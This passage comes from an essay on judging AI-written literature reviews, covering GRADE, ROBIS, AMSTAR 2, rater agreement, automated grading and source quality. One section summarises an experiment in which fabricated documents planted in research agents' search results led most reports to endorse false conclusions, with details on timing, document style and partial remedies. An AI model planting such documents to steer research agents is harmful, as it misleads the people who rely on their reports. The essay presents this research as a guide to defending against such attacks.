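She has followed the method properly and reached the wrong answer. Following GRADE, she set aside the weak study and lowered the certainty one level for applying results from older students to all pupils. But the 0.4 should have been 0.04, and two trials are missing. Suppose those trials also had 800 secondary pupils each, and measured effects of 0.01 and −0.02. The three school trials then average 0.01, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.09. The university result of 0.3 is now much higher than the rest, plausibly because of the students' age and setting, so she leaves it out of a rating for schools. The interval is entirely between −0.1 and 0.1, so the certainty is now high that the chatbot makes little or no difference for secondary pupils. For eight-year-olds the certainty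 is moderate, because no trial included them.

GRADE was designed for people who have already searched thoroughly and copied the results correctly. None of GRADE's five reasons for rating evidence down covers a misquoted number. The missing trials are closer to publication bias, but they had been published, in journals the agent could not open. Guyatt and colleagues do discuss poor searches under publication bias, citing a review of a hives treatment in which 24 of the 34 relevant trials were in Chinese. But a rater who sees only the finished review has little reason to suspect that anything is missing.

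### What a single grade combines

Risk of bias concerns source quality. Publication bias belongs under selection, although researchers, journals and funders do the selecting before any reviewer starts to search. Indirectness concerns inference because it is the gap between what the studies examined and what the review concludes. Inconsistency and imprecision also belong mostly under inference. A small trial can be a good source on what happened to its own participants but provide too little evidence for a firm general conclusion. In the terms of informal logic, indirectness is a problem of relevance and imprecision is one of sufficiency.

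Some problems span these categories. Suppose a trial measured both exam scores and attendance, and the researchers published only the attendance results because the scores were disappointing. Guyatt and colleagues treat this as publication bias. If the researchers had measured exam scores in several ways and published only the most flattering result, it would count as risk of bias. The researchers withheld unwelcome results in both cases, but the reader has no exam result in the first case and a misleading one in the second.

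The final rating combines all five judgments, and readers can't recover them from it. Schünemann and colleagues show a table of findings on probiotics for children taking antibiotics, in which the evidence on two outcomes is rated low for different reasons. The reasons are risk of bias and inconsistency for side effects, and imprecision and inconsistency for how long diarrhoea lasts. If each of the five reasons can lower a rating by up to two levels, a rating can fall from high to low in 15 ways. The five reasons need different remedies, such as better-run trials, larger ones, trials in primary schools or a search for unpublished results.

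Cochrane therefore requires authors to justify each rating, usually in notes below the table. The official would learn more from these notes than from the word "low". Under GRADE, raters make the judgments separately and combine them only at the end, and Johnson's urn experiment suggested that people need help doing roughly this. But GRADE combines the judgments by counting levels, which is much cruder than using a likelihood ratio. It lowers the rating by one level for a serious flaw in randomisation and by one level for a serious shortage of participants, however much each changes the probability that the treatment works.

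Raters also consider the results when they judge risk of bias. If studies at high risk of bias carry most of the weight, Guyatt and colleagues usually lower the rating. If there is a good amount of evidence from studies at low risk, they first compare the results of the two groups. In a review of steroids for pneumonia, patients given steroids left hospital one day sooner in the low-risk trials and 4.4 days sooner in the high-risk trials. The reviewers used only the low-risk trials and did not lower the rating. In a review of colostrum for premature babies, the two groups of trials found similar effects, so the reviewers used all of them and did not lower the rating. They reasoned that a risk of bias doesn't always lead to bias, and that the flaws in these trials had apparently had little effect on the results.

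The reviewers assess the methods first and compare the results in a separate step, but double counting is still possible. Guyatt and colleagues warn that some risk-of-bias tools include questions about indirectness or imprecision, so a rater who uses them may lower the certainty twice for the same problem.

### Why certainty is separate from the recommendation

GRADE's developers care most about separating the certainty of the evidence from the strength of a recommendation. Earlier grading systems often gave one grade for both. The *GRADE Handbook* (Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues, 2013) calls this separation GRADE's defining feature and gives examples where the two do not match.

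High-quality trials show that adding chemotherapy to radiotherapy extends the lives of people with a certain advanced lung cancer by a few months on average. But chemotherapy is hard on patients, and some would reasonably refuse it, so a panel may recommend it only weakly. For severe infection, no randomised trial has compared rapid antibiotics with waiting, and observational research provides only low-certainty evidence. Yet a panel would very likely strongly recommend rapid antibiotics because the benefits so clearly outweigh the harms. Such cases are exceptions, and Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 7*, generally reserve strong recommendations for evidence of moderate or high certainty.

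So even with a flawless review, the official would still have to consider the chatbot's price, the teachers' time and what else the money could pay for before deciding whether to buy it. The *Handbook* advises systematic reviewers to stop once they have rated the evidence, and to leave recommendations to a panel that can weigh such things. A deep research agent asked "should schools buy this?" will usually rate the evidence and make a recommendation in the same text. A sentence such as "schools should adopt chatbot feedback" then depends on unstated judgments about cost and value as well as on the evidence, and checking the sources will not reveal those judgments.

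GRADE's distinction between certainty of evidence and recommendations differs from the distinction between source quality and inferential quality. Rating the certainty of evidence already involves judging both sources and inferences. A recommendation adds a further inference, from what is probably true to what someone should do.

### ROBIS and AMSTAR 2

GRADE assumes that a review is competent, so somebody has to check that it is. This check is needed even when the authors are human. *Guidance to best tools and practices for systematic reviews* (Kolaski, Logan and Ioannidis, 2023) reports that in a sample of clinical guidelines from 2017 and 2018, more than half rested on evidence syntheses that did not use even basic systematic methods. The paper distinguishes tools for judging a review from tools for rating the certainty of a body of evidence. The two can give very different results, since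 an excellent review may cover terrible studies, provided it makes clear that they are terrible, and a careless one may cover excellent trials.

Penny Whiting and colleagues published ROBIS, a tool for assessing the risk of bias in a systematic review, in 2016. An assessor can first check that the review addresses the question she cares about. She then works through four domains, answering a set of questions in each, and finishes with an overall judgment. The domains come close to the four faults in the homework review:

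| Part of ROBIS | What the assessor looks for | Fault in the homework review |
|---|---|---|
| Study eligibility criteria | Sensible rules, fixed in advance, about which studies count | In effect, only studies that were free to read counted |
| Identification and selection of studies | A search likely to find most of the eligible studies | Two trials are missing |
| Data collection and study appraisal | Precautions against copying errors, and a formal assessment of each study's risk of bias | 0.04 became 0.4, and nobody assessed the before-and-after study |
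| Synthesis and findings | A suitable way of combining results that deals with differences and biases | The before-and-after study got a lot of weight |
| Overall judgment | Conclusions that address the concerns above and consider how relevant the studies are to the question | A result from university students became a claim about all pupils |

Unlike GRADE, ROBIS assigns every fault to a domain. However, its third domain covers both misquoted numbers and weak studies, which need different fixes.

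ROBIS also mostly judges a review's process, a limitation that matters more for AI-written reviews than for human ones. The assessor asks whether the reviewers tried to minimise errors in collecting data, for instance by having two people extract the numbers independently. This is reasonable when she can't recheck every figure, but it doesn't establish whether the numbers are right. A deep research report usually has no methods section, so many of the answers for the homework review would be "no information", and the assessor still wouldn't know how the agent chose its studies.

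AMSTAR 2, which Beverley Shea and colleagues published in 2017, is a 16-item checklist for reviews of health-care interventions. The seven critical items cover whether the reviewers wrote a protocol beforehand, searched adequately, justified the studies they excluded, assessed risk of bias, combined results properly, considered risk of bias when interpreting them, and investigated publication bias. One critical flaw makes confidence in the review low, and two or more make it critically low, however well the reviewers did on the other items. This rule prevents a good protocol from compensating for an inadequate search, as it could if the items were added up into a score.

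AMSTAR 2 would rate the homework review critically low on several separate grounds. Most deep research reports would get the same rating, since they seldom include a protocol or a list of excluded studies. The rating is fair by medical standards, but if nearly every AI-written review gets it, it can't help the official decide which ones to trust, just as the B2 rating lost its value when officers gave it to most reports. AMSTAR 2 might be more useful to the agents' developers, who could have the agents record a protocol and list the studies they rejected.

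### How well raters agree

If two competent people often give the same evidence different grades, an overseer should be cautious about relying on one person's grade. Simple percentages exaggerate agreement, because some matches happen by chance. Suppose two raters each call 80% of studies sound, without reading them. They will both say "sound" 64% of the time and both say "unsound" 4% of the time, and so agree on 68% of studies. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

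kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If these raters in fact agreed on 80% of studies, kappa would be (0.80 − 0.68) / 0.32, or about 0.38. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By a common convention, 0.21 to 0.40 is fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect.

In *From the Trenches*, Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues (2012) applied GRADE to three of their own systematic reviews, on treatments for bronchiolitis in children, torn shoulder tendons and pain after hip fracture. Two experienced reviewers without formal training in GRADE independently rated each combination of treatment and outcome, but did not rate publication bias. The table gives kappa, or the percentage of matching ratings where kappa couldn't be calculated because a reviewer had given the same answer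 every time.

| | Bronchiolitis (51 ratings) | Shoulder (24 ratings) | Hip fracture (36 ratings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | 0.41 | 33% | 0.06 |
| Consistency | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.79 |
| Directness | 41% | 100% | 100% |
| Precision | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Overall certainty | 0.44 | 58% | 0.18 |

The reviewers agreed best on consistency, where they could often rely on a standard statistic. They agreed poorly on precision, though it might seem the most mechanical judgment, because nobody had settled in advance how large an effect had to be to matter, and many outcomes had no pooled estimate to examine. AI-written literature reviews seldom pool their results either, so an overseer would have the same problem.

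The perfect scores for directness are less reassuring than they look, because Hartling and colleagues considered only whether the studies measured the outcome itself and compared the treatments directly. They did not consider whether the participants resembled the people in the question, which is the judgment needed to apply findings from university students to eight-year-olds.

*A checklist designed to aid consistency and reproducibility of GRADE assessments* (Meader, King and colleagues, 2014) included that question among the roughly 30 smaller questions it broke GRADE into. Pairs of reviewers at the University of York answered them for one outcome in each of 29 meta-analyses, which statistically pool the results of several studies. Agreement was substantial or better on 70% of the questions. Kappa was 0.89 for whether the trials had assigned participants randomly, and 1 for several factual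 questions, such as the size of the typical trial. It was only 0.25 for whether the trials had reported the outcome consistently, and agreement was worse than chance on whether the studies' participants and treatments were applicable to the question under review.

The reviewers could have agreed on most of the meta-analyses despite that last result. Suppose each answered "yes" for 28 of the 29 meta-analyses and "no" for one, but chose different ones. They would agree on 27 out of 29, or 93%, and kappa would still be −0.04, because two people who nearly always say "yes" would match about 93% of the time by chance. Meader and colleagues published only kappa for these questions, so we don't know how often the reviewers disagreed. They also suggest that the target population may not have been clear enough. The study gives no evidence that people can reliably spot the rare case in which a meta-analysis's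 studies don't apply.

Answering the questions took a median of 30 minutes for one outcome, even with a published systematic review to work from. Meader and colleagues did not test whether the pairs would have reached the same final grade. Two reviewers can agree on every fact about a trial and still disagree about whether its flaws justify lowering the grade by one level or two.

Ratings are more consistent when several people contribute to them. Meader and colleagues describe a 2013 evaluation by the GRADE Working Group in which single raters, both students and experienced members, agreed moderately with one another. Agreement was higher between pairs of experienced members who settled on a joint rating. Similarly, a dependable score under Directive 203 took at least three raters.

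The tools for assessing individual studies have similar problems. RoB 2, Cochrane's current tool for randomised trials, has questions on five sources of bias, but studies have found low agreement between its users. Guyatt and colleagues also report that teams often use ROBINS-I incorrectly and find it demanding. They favour simpler tools, and mention the Newcastle-Ottawa Scale as an option for non-randomised studies. Kolaski and colleagues think much less of that scale, and point out that many authors justify using it by citing a paper that recommends against it.

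Assessors must also decide how many flaws make a study high-risk. Guyatt and colleagues compare three reviews with thresholds of one, two and three flaws. They would accept a threshold of one or two but find three questionable, and they doubt that anyone will ever establish the right number, because nobody knows how often a risk of bias produces actual bias. An overseer who reads that a study is "at high risk of bias" therefore needs to know which tool and threshold the assessor used.

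### AI tools that grade evidence

Because grading is slow, researchers have been trying to automate it for more than a decade. *Toward automating GRADE classification* (2025) compared human ratings of 115 Cochrane reviews with those of URSE, a system that uses an adapted version of GRADE. The ratings matched 63.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.44, which implies that about 34% would have matched by chance. The best overall agreement between Hartling's human pairs was also 0.44, though they rated different reviews and URSE used a modified method.

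URSE's accuracy was 97% on imprecision, which it assessed from the number of participants, and 90% on the statistic for inconsistency, but 73% on risk of bias. The reported scores omit indirectness. URSE's version of GRADE includes a score from AMSTAR, the predecessor of AMSTAR 2, so it mixes the quality of the review into the certainty of the evidence.

Language models have had a more direct test, though on models that are now old. Woelfle and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Human-AI Collaboration for Common Evidence Appraisal Tools*, had five models assess 112 systematic reviews with AMSTAR and with PRISMA, a checklist of what a review should report. The models also assessed 56 trials with PRECIS-2, which rates how closely a trial resembles everyday practice. The researchers scored humans and models against a human consensus:

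| | One human | Best single model | Human and model, where they agreed | Left undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISMA | 89% | 70% | 89–96% | 25–35% |
| AMSTAR | 89% | 74% | 91–95% | 27–30% |
| PRECIS-2 | 75% | 55% | 80–86% | 71–76% |

Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in early 2024, had the best scores for PRISMA and AMSTAR, so the second column shows little about what models can do at the end of 2026. The results of pairing a human with a model are of more lasting interest. The researchers kept a rating only if the two agreed and left the rest undecided. For AMSTAR, this settled about 70% of the ratings with few errors, so a second person would have needed to check only the rest. For PRECIS-2, it saved very little work because the human and model disagreed most of the time.

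PRISMA and AMSTAR mainly require a reader to check whether the authors did something and reported it. PRECIS-2 requires the reader to judge how a trial relates to the world outside it, which both humans and models found harder. Developers of automated systems have often left this kind of judgment to people. In *A semi-automated approach facilitated the assessment of the certainty of evidence*, for example, decision rules generated the ratings after two human reviewers assessed how directly each study bore on the question.

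The GRADE Working Group is building an official tool, GRADErater. Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues (2026), in *AI-enabled GRADE*, describe a first version that applies explicit decision rules to each reason for lowering certainty, under human oversight. The rules come from official GRADE guidance, and experts in the method have validated them. The developers plan to add generative AI later. When they published the plan, they were still evaluating the rules and the interface and had not yet sought the Working Group's formal approval.

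Gordon Guyatt, one of GRADE's founders, is working on a separate AI tool with his group. *GRADE Meets AI* (Guyatt, 2026) lists what a human still has to specify for this tool, including the exact question, the threshold, the smallest effect that matters for every outcome, and how much high-risk evidence is too much. Several of these are choices about what people value, and a more capable model would not remove the need to make them. In the homework example, somebody at the ministry had to decide that a gain of 0.1 standard deviations was worth having. With a threshold of 0.02, the corrected evidence would have been far too imprecise to show that the chatbot makes no important difference.

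Most automated tools also share GRADE's focus on trials. *Automated tools for evidence quality assessment* (2026), a survey of the field, found 12 tools. Of these, 58% were for randomised trials, and half were still experimental.

### Fields without trials

Deep research agents write about economics, computer science, law and history as well as medicine. A common objection to using GRADE outside medicine is that almost all the evidence would start with a rating of low. If most of it ends up rated low or very low, readers can no longer use the grades to tell good work from bad.

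Hartling and colleagues had this problem within medicine. GRADE puts all non-randomised studies in one category, so a careful comparison of similar patients starts at the same level as a single group measured before and after treatment. They thought some designs should start higher, and in the shoulder review they gave better ratings to studies that followed patients forward in time and adjusted for differences between them. They were also uneasy about comparing grades across topics, because some of the bronchiolitis evidence came from the largest trial in its field, which was well run, but was graded no higher than shoulder evidence largely from non-randomised studies.

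Kolaski and colleagues report that even trained methodologists disagree about what to call a study's design, and that the usual design labels may not suit education or economics. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* notes that other researchers have criticised GRADE for ranking trials above non-randomised studies.

GRADE's defenders have several replies. A low starting level can be correct. The before-and-after study in the homework review is weak evidence, and would be just as weak if nobody had ever run a randomised trial in education. The method also allows for cases where randomisation adds little. Guyatt and colleagues describe a study of 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy. It gave high-certainty evidence of how often the procedure causes bleeding or a perforated bowel, even without a comparison group, because those events are so rare otherwise that such a group would have shown almost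 none. People can also still act on low-certainty evidence, as the example of rapid antibiotics shows.

These replies are most convincing where effects are large or the alternative is obvious. They are less convincing in education, where an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation may be worth having and few interventions come close to doubling an outcome. A careful non-randomised study of the chatbot would usually stay at "low", the same grade as much worse studies. Raters who start at "high" with ROBINS-I have more room to explain their reasons, but they should reach the same final grade.

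Another difficulty is that many claims in a literature review are not about effects. "Most recent systems use several agents" and "economists disagree about the cause" have no treatment or comparison group. The Working Group includes education and justice in its mission, and for qualitative research it defines certainty as the extent to which a finding reasonably represents the thing it describes. This definition applies to more kinds of claims, but a rater still has to work out what would count as imprecision in a claim about what economists think.

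The questions behind GRADE's five reasons for lowering a rating are easier to apply elsewhere than its certainty levels. An overseer can ask of nearly any claim whether the sources had flaws that could have biased their findings, whether they agree, whether they are about the same thing as the conclusion, whether there are enough of them, and whether contrary evidence is likely to be missing. She should record the answers separately rather than combine them into a grade whose starting point depends on randomisation. She should not call the result GRADE, because the GRADE Working Group discourages modified versions.

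## Source quality: whether the evidence deserves trust

Risk-of-bias tools suit trials and a few other study designs, but an AI-written review may cite a preprint, a company's website or a Reddit thread. The education official needs a way to judge each source on the point the review cites it for. In practice, she has to ask how likely the source would be to report that point if it were false, which is f in the formula for a doubtful report.

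### Prestige, relevance and truth

Reputation is easier to measure than quality, so automatic graders often measure reputation. *DREAM* (2026), a benchmark for deep research agents, uses a language model to score the trustworthiness of each link's web domain. Every paper on nature.com therefore gets the same score, whatever its methods. *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI news answers, scores a source only on its type, such as scholarly or commercial, and on whether a state controls the outlet. *SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring quality, with separate scores for the accuracy, objectivity and authority of 3,996 cited web sources. But *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, found no benchmark that traces a claim from the citation to the passage and then assesses the source's reliability.

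A publisher's reputation is a reasonable first guess at a paper's quality when the official knows nothing else, because editors and reviewers stop some bad work. But reputation reflects the average of everything the publisher puts out, so it should count for much less once she has read the paper's methods.

Relevance is also separate from source quality. Search engines rank pages by how well they match the query, so nearly all of an agent's sources will be relevant. The before-and-after study in the homework review covers the right product and outcome but is still a poor source on whether the chatbot works. An excellent trial of reading software would be a good source, but it would have little to do with her question.

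An unreliable source can still make a true claim. If large trials later showed that the chatbot works, the before-and-after study would have been right by luck, because it would have shown a gain even if the chatbot didn't work. And even a well-run trial will sometimes give the wrong answer by chance. So when the official confirms a claim elsewhere, she still doesn't know whether to trust its source on the claims she can't confirm.

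### Hard cases

Suppose the homework review takes its description of a marking scheme from a paper that a journal later retracted. Whether the description can still be trusted depends largely on the reason for the retraction. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, tallied the reasons in retraction notices for about 12,650 papers, with many notices giving more than one. Errors or unreliable results appeared in 27% of them, paper mills or manipulated peer review in 22%, problems with images in 17%, plagiarism in 11%, duplicate publication in 10%, and falsified or fabricated data in 7%. A paper published twice may be entirely accurate. Even a paper with invented exam results can describe a real marking scheme correctly, and a reader can test the description by following it. But that paper is no evidence that the scheme produces consistent marks, because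 that claim would rest on the invented results. The official can accept the citation for the scheme's steps, provided the review mentions the retraction.

*Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes a score that makes a similar distinction. A review's score falls if it uses retracted work as support without a warning, but not if it discusses that work neutrally. The score is 1 minus the fraction of supporting citations that are to retracted work and carry no warning. One such citation among 50 lowers the score by only 0.02, even if the whole conclusion depends on it, so the score is better suited to comparing systems than to judging one review.

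A preprint is a paper posted before a journal has reviewed it, and some findings in a preprint can deserve more trust than others. Gracia's preprint is a careful one. Gracia wrote down the method and expected result of each measurement in advance, published the plans, and reports that six controls failed. Gracia also discloses that a single AI model did almost all the reading and classifying. These details help a reader judge each finding separately. To count retracted papers in a training dataset, Gracia matched titles and then checked 150 matches, of which 145 were right, so the count deserves a fair amount of trust. An attempt to find out how later papers use retracted work failed its control, and Gracia presents those results only as individual cases.

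The opposite case is a poor study in a famous, selective journal. *Nature* published and later retracted a paper that reported superconductivity at close to everyday conditions. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) quotes the retraction notice, according to which the paper gave an inaccurate account of where the materials came from, what the researchers measured and how they processed the data. The paper had passed peer review, and a score based on its web domain would be the same before and after the retraction. Most poor studies never get a retraction notice, so the official would have to find the problem in the methods.

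### What AI systems cite

The largest measurement of source quality covers chatbots with web search, which do less work per question than deep research agents. For *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) asked ten such models 11,200 questions from online expert communities and classified 761,495 of the resulting citations. Blogs and social media made up 29.2%, company websites 21.1%, official institutions 17.5% and research papers 8.8%. The researchers also rated how well each type of source suits each subject, so a personal blog is suitable for cooking but not for medicine. They found that 27.1% of the citations came from unsuitable sources. Their choice of subjects in which companies have something to sell may have raised this figure, but forums often blocked their crawler, which probably lowered it. Because the ratings consider only the type of source, they count a badly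 run trial as suitable for a medical question but not a blog by a leading cancer specialist.

Unsuitable sources and misreported sources were nearly separate problems. If the faults that Seo and colleagues measured were unrelated, about 18% of citations would have an unsuitable source and no other fault. The actual figure was 19.8%. Some models did well on one problem and badly on the other. GPT-5 used unsuitable sources in only 8.0% of its citations but misreported them in 42.3%, while Claude Haiku used unsuitable sources in 30.1% and misreported sources in 12.3%. An overseer would much prefer Claude Haiku after checking only whether pages matched their citations, but would prefer GPT-5 after reading only the list of sources.

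The mix of sources also varies with the subject and the language. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. Among citations to the 25 most-cited websites, 33.0% went to government sites, 15.2% to Wikipedia, 14.6% to academic sites and 8.8% to social media. But these 25 sites received less than a quarter of all citations, and most other sites appeared only once or twice. For Chinese-language AI search, *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) reports 28.8% for news media, 16.4% for social media and independent creators, and 12.9% for company sites.

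Allaham and Diakopoulos also ran the cited pages through a detector of AI-written text, which flagged about 16% of those they could retrieve. The true share may be higher, because the detector missed about 31% of articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-written. AI-written text can be accurate, but a page that a chatbot wrote by summarising other pages does not independently confirm them.

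Studies of deep research agents are much smaller. Azime, Belay and Tonja (2025), in *Evaluation Sheet for Deep Research*, had OpenAI's and Google's agents write surveys of language technology for Ethiopia, Nigeria and Kenya. Both agents cited Facebook and Reddit and relied mostly on existing surveys and summaries instead of the original papers. In a test for *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), a guide for life scientists, Gemini's agent included 5 to 10 non-academic sources and 3 to 8 review articles per run, although the prompt had ruled out both. The companies have since updated these products. Ai2's Asta avoids blogs because it searches only an index of academic papers. However, the index has about 108 million abstracts and the full text of only about 12 million papers, according to *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System*, so Asta often lacks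 access to a study's methods.

Some agents don't look at the methods even when they could. Sharma and Suchdev (2026), in *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities*, had two agents compare Microsoft and Alphabet as businesses. The agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 had a tool for opening web pages but never used it in 18 runs, and wrote every report from search results. An agent that reads only search results has to judge a source largely by its name.

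### Which sources models believe

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested how much a source's name matters when the content is held fixed. They gave 13 language models two conflicting claims about an invented person, building or event, each attributed to an invented source. The models generally favoured government bodies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media accounts.

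This is a sensible default, but repetition overturned it. When the same table from the same social media account appeared twice, all 13 models preferred it to the government's version. When two different accounts agreed but their table appeared only once, the models stayed with the government. Repeated text therefore mattered more than the number of sources. An instruction to assess credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough. Extra training combined with a prompt about credibility reduced the effect by up to 79% in one small model. On the web, dozens of sites may copy one press release, so an agent with this weakness could mistake a single source for a consensus.

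Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, found similar preferences among real publications. They showed 12 models pairs of texts with the same content but different publishers' names. The preferences partly depended on the subject. When recommending reading, the models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for health papers and 19% of the time for computer vision papers. They also preferred journals with more highly cited papers. With real articles on 3,855 news events, swapping the outlets' names changed which articles the models selected, and telling them not to favour any outlet did little to reduce this effect. The models' stated preferences often differed from the ones they acted on, so the official can't rely on asking an agent which sources it favours.

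Both studies used models that are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and most of the tests made the model choose one side, whereas a review could have reported both. Still, the studies show that models can respond strongly to signs of prestige and familiarity that are unrelated to how the evidence was obtained.

### One false document

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested how research agents handle fabricated sources. For each of 100 research tasks, they had a language model invent a false conclusion and write documents to support it, then added the documents to the agents' search results. For a question about simulating catalysts, the documents described a nonexistent feature of a chemistry program and reported that 92% of research groups in the field had adopted it. The researchers ran two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with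 three language models. They counted only reports that endorsed the false conclusion.

No report reached the false conclusion without a false document, but an average of 54.7% did with one. Adding more false documents made little difference, as the average peaked at 61.0% with three and fell to 58.3% with five. Whether they appeared at the top or bottom of the search results also mattered little.

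Timing mattered far more. This part of the experiment allowed up to three documents per run. When the documents appeared in the first search, 40.5% of reports adopted the false conclusion. The figure was 44.2% when they could appear in later searches and 85.5% when they arrived just before the final write-up. This is probably because an agent that finds a false claim early may still find something that contradicts it. If the official has a log of the agent's searches, she should look closely at what it found last.

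Zhu and colleagues then varied how the documents looked and repeated this part with Google's Gemini Deep Research. The table gives the share of reports that adopted the false conclusion. The authority rows use documents written as research papers, and the style rows use high-authority institutions.

| | Open-source agents (average) | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| High-authority institution | 61.0% | 54% |
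| Medium authority | 57.7% | 46% |
| Low authority | 46.2% | 8% |
| Research paper | 61.0% | 54% |
| Blog | 53.0% | 41% |
| News article | 44.0% | 34% |
| Social media post | 37.5% | 28% |

The open-source agents were influenced more by whether a document looked like a research paper than by whether it came from a distinguished institution. The gap between papers and posts was 23.5 percentage points, while the gap between high and low authority was 14.8. Gemini showed the reverse, with gaps of 26 points for style and 46 for authority, but its results aren't strictly comparable because the researchers had to give it the documents directly instead of through its web search. Anyone can fake a paper's style or an institution's name, and in this experiment a language model had made up both the papers and the institutions.

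Before the experiment, five language models with web search had each judged every one of these documents misleading. This perfect record is partly an effect of the design, because Zhu and colleagues kept a document only once all five models had rejected it, rewriting it if necessary. The record therefore doesn't show how many convincing fakes such models would catch, or how many sound papers they would wrongly reject. But three of the five also powered the agents, so the same model could recognise a document as misleading when asked about it directly and still believe it while writing a report.

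This means the official can't assume that anyone vetted the sources just because a very capable model wrote the report. It also suggests taking an easy precaution by giving a separate model web access and one important source at a time, and asking whether the source's main claim holds up.

Zhu and colleagues tried two less targeted remedies on DeerFlow, where between 60% and 76% of reports had adopted the false conclusion, depending on the model. An instruction to treat retrieved information as unverified until reliable evidence supported it reduced the range to 37–57%. A second agent that checked the finished report claim by claim reduced it to 20–58%. With both remedies, the range was 15–62%. The 62% came from the weakest of the three models, which did worse with both remedies than with either alone. The checking agent searched the same contaminated pool, so it could find the false document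 again and take it as confirmation. A later check is safer if it uses evidence from outside the agent's own search.

These documents were also easier to expose than an ordinary weak study, because a search can reveal that a software feature doesn't exist. The before-and-after study in the homework review is real, and a search may find nothing that contradicts it. Thelwall's results suggest that asking a model about a study's methods can be much less useful. Three models without web access reported "clear errors" in 58% to almost 100% of published articles, depending on the model and the journal. Thelwall looked at 30 of the articles and found only two in which the alleged error was plausible and more than minor.

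### Retracted papers

A retraction notice is the clearest public warning about a source, and models often miss it. Thelwall gave the same three models the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers that had attracted a lot of attention online. The journals had retracted all of them at least nine months before the models' training data ended. The models wrongly classified between 82% and 88% of these papers as not retracted, and when they did recognise a retraction, they usually got the details wrong. They almost never classified a sound paper as retracted. Because models of this kind miss most retractions, the lack of a warning from one is hardly any reassurance about a paper.

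The result applies only to models that cannot search the web. A model that can search should do much better, but only if it runs the search. *Dead Science Walking* describes a 2025 study in which ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Grok used 84 of 93 retracted stem-cell articles in their answers.

The models' training data may be part of the reason. Gracia estimates that peS2o, a public collection of papers for training language models, includes about 12,200 retracted papers, and that it contains no mention of the retraction for 79% of them. Human authors miss retractions too. In a random sample of 397 retracted papers, Gracia found that 53% had at least one citation from a year or more after the retraction.

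But it is easy to find out whether a paper has been retracted. OpenAlex, a public index of research papers, flags 392 of those 397 papers as retracted. Models also use such labels well. In a related test, Gracia showed five models an original passage of European Union law beside its official correction. Without labels, the models chose the correction 53% of the time, little better than guessing. When the passages had dates and a label marking the correction, the four larger models chose the correction at least 99% of the time. The official, or a simple program, should look up the status of every important source rather than rely on a model's memory.

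### Appraising the sources behind the decisive claims

The official cannot appraise every source behind 200 claims, but she only needs to appraise those behind the decisive claims, the ones whose failure would change the review's conclusion. She can start from the conclusion, list the claims it depends on, and write beside each one the source and the exact finding the review takes from it. The list of sources will usually be much shorter than the list of citations. Asta's reports, for example, have about 75 in-text citations but cite only about 25 different papers.

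She then judges how far to trust each source on the specific claim it is cited for. The chatbot maker's website is a good source for the chatbot's price but a poor one for its effect on exam scores. If the link leads to a news story or a survey article, she should find the original study, and count ten articles about one study as one source. After checking for a retraction, she asks how the authors could have known what they report, and whether they would have reported it even if it were false.

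In the homework review, the claim that the chatbot raised scores at one school rests on the before-and-after study. Even if that study appeared in an excellent journal and nobody has retracted it, it had no comparison group, so the official should mark it as unfit to support this claim. She doesn't have to decide whether the chatbot worked at that school. An ordinary fact-check would not help her, because the scores did rise.

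Whether this matters to the conclusion depends on the other sources. If she deleted the study now, the review would still include reported gains of 0.4 standard deviations in secondary schools and 0.3 among university students. Once she corrects the 0.4 to 0.04, the weak study is the only evidence in the review of a substantial gain in any school. Because correcting one source can make another decisive, she needs to go back over her list after each correction.

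## Selection: what the review left out

The official can appraise every source on her list and still be misled, because the list contains only what the agent chose to cite. In the earlier example of selective citation, an agent looked through ten trials and cited one that showed a gain. The trial was excellent and the agent quoted it correctly, but the citation was almost worthless as evidence. Neither a better source nor more careful reasoning from the same source would fix this.

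What an agent reads first affects what it looks for next, so the documents it opens are not a random sample. In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect with a public research agent and 36 debatable claims, each with a fixed set of documents. They scored every document from −1 (against the claim) to 1 (for it). The agent searched each set twice, once with the supporting documents ranked first and once with the opposing ones first. After it had opened two documents, the average score of the documents it had read differed by 0.58 between the two rankings. By the fourth search, its queries differed in 64% of the paired runs. Two documents is a very short search, and in a similar test on medical questions, with four rounds of searching, the gap was 0.24. The DeepTRACE audit of AI search tools also found one-sidedness in finished answers.

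### Missed, blocked or unused

A relevant study can be missing from the review because the search never returned it, the agent could not open it, or the agent had it and didn't use it.

In *TaxoBench* (2026), which compares agents with human-written surveys, the best deep research agent found only 20.9% of the papers the experts had cited. Three newer agents tested later found at most 25.1%, and the gain came mainly from listing more papers, many of them irrelevant. Some studies are hard to find because their titles and abstracts don't mention what makes them relevant. In *MetaSyn*, Xie, Su and colleagues (2026) found that search methods did poorly on a review of how women take part in delivering water and sanitation programmes, since titles seldom mention that role. The two trials missing from the homework review might have called the chatbot "automated formative feedback".

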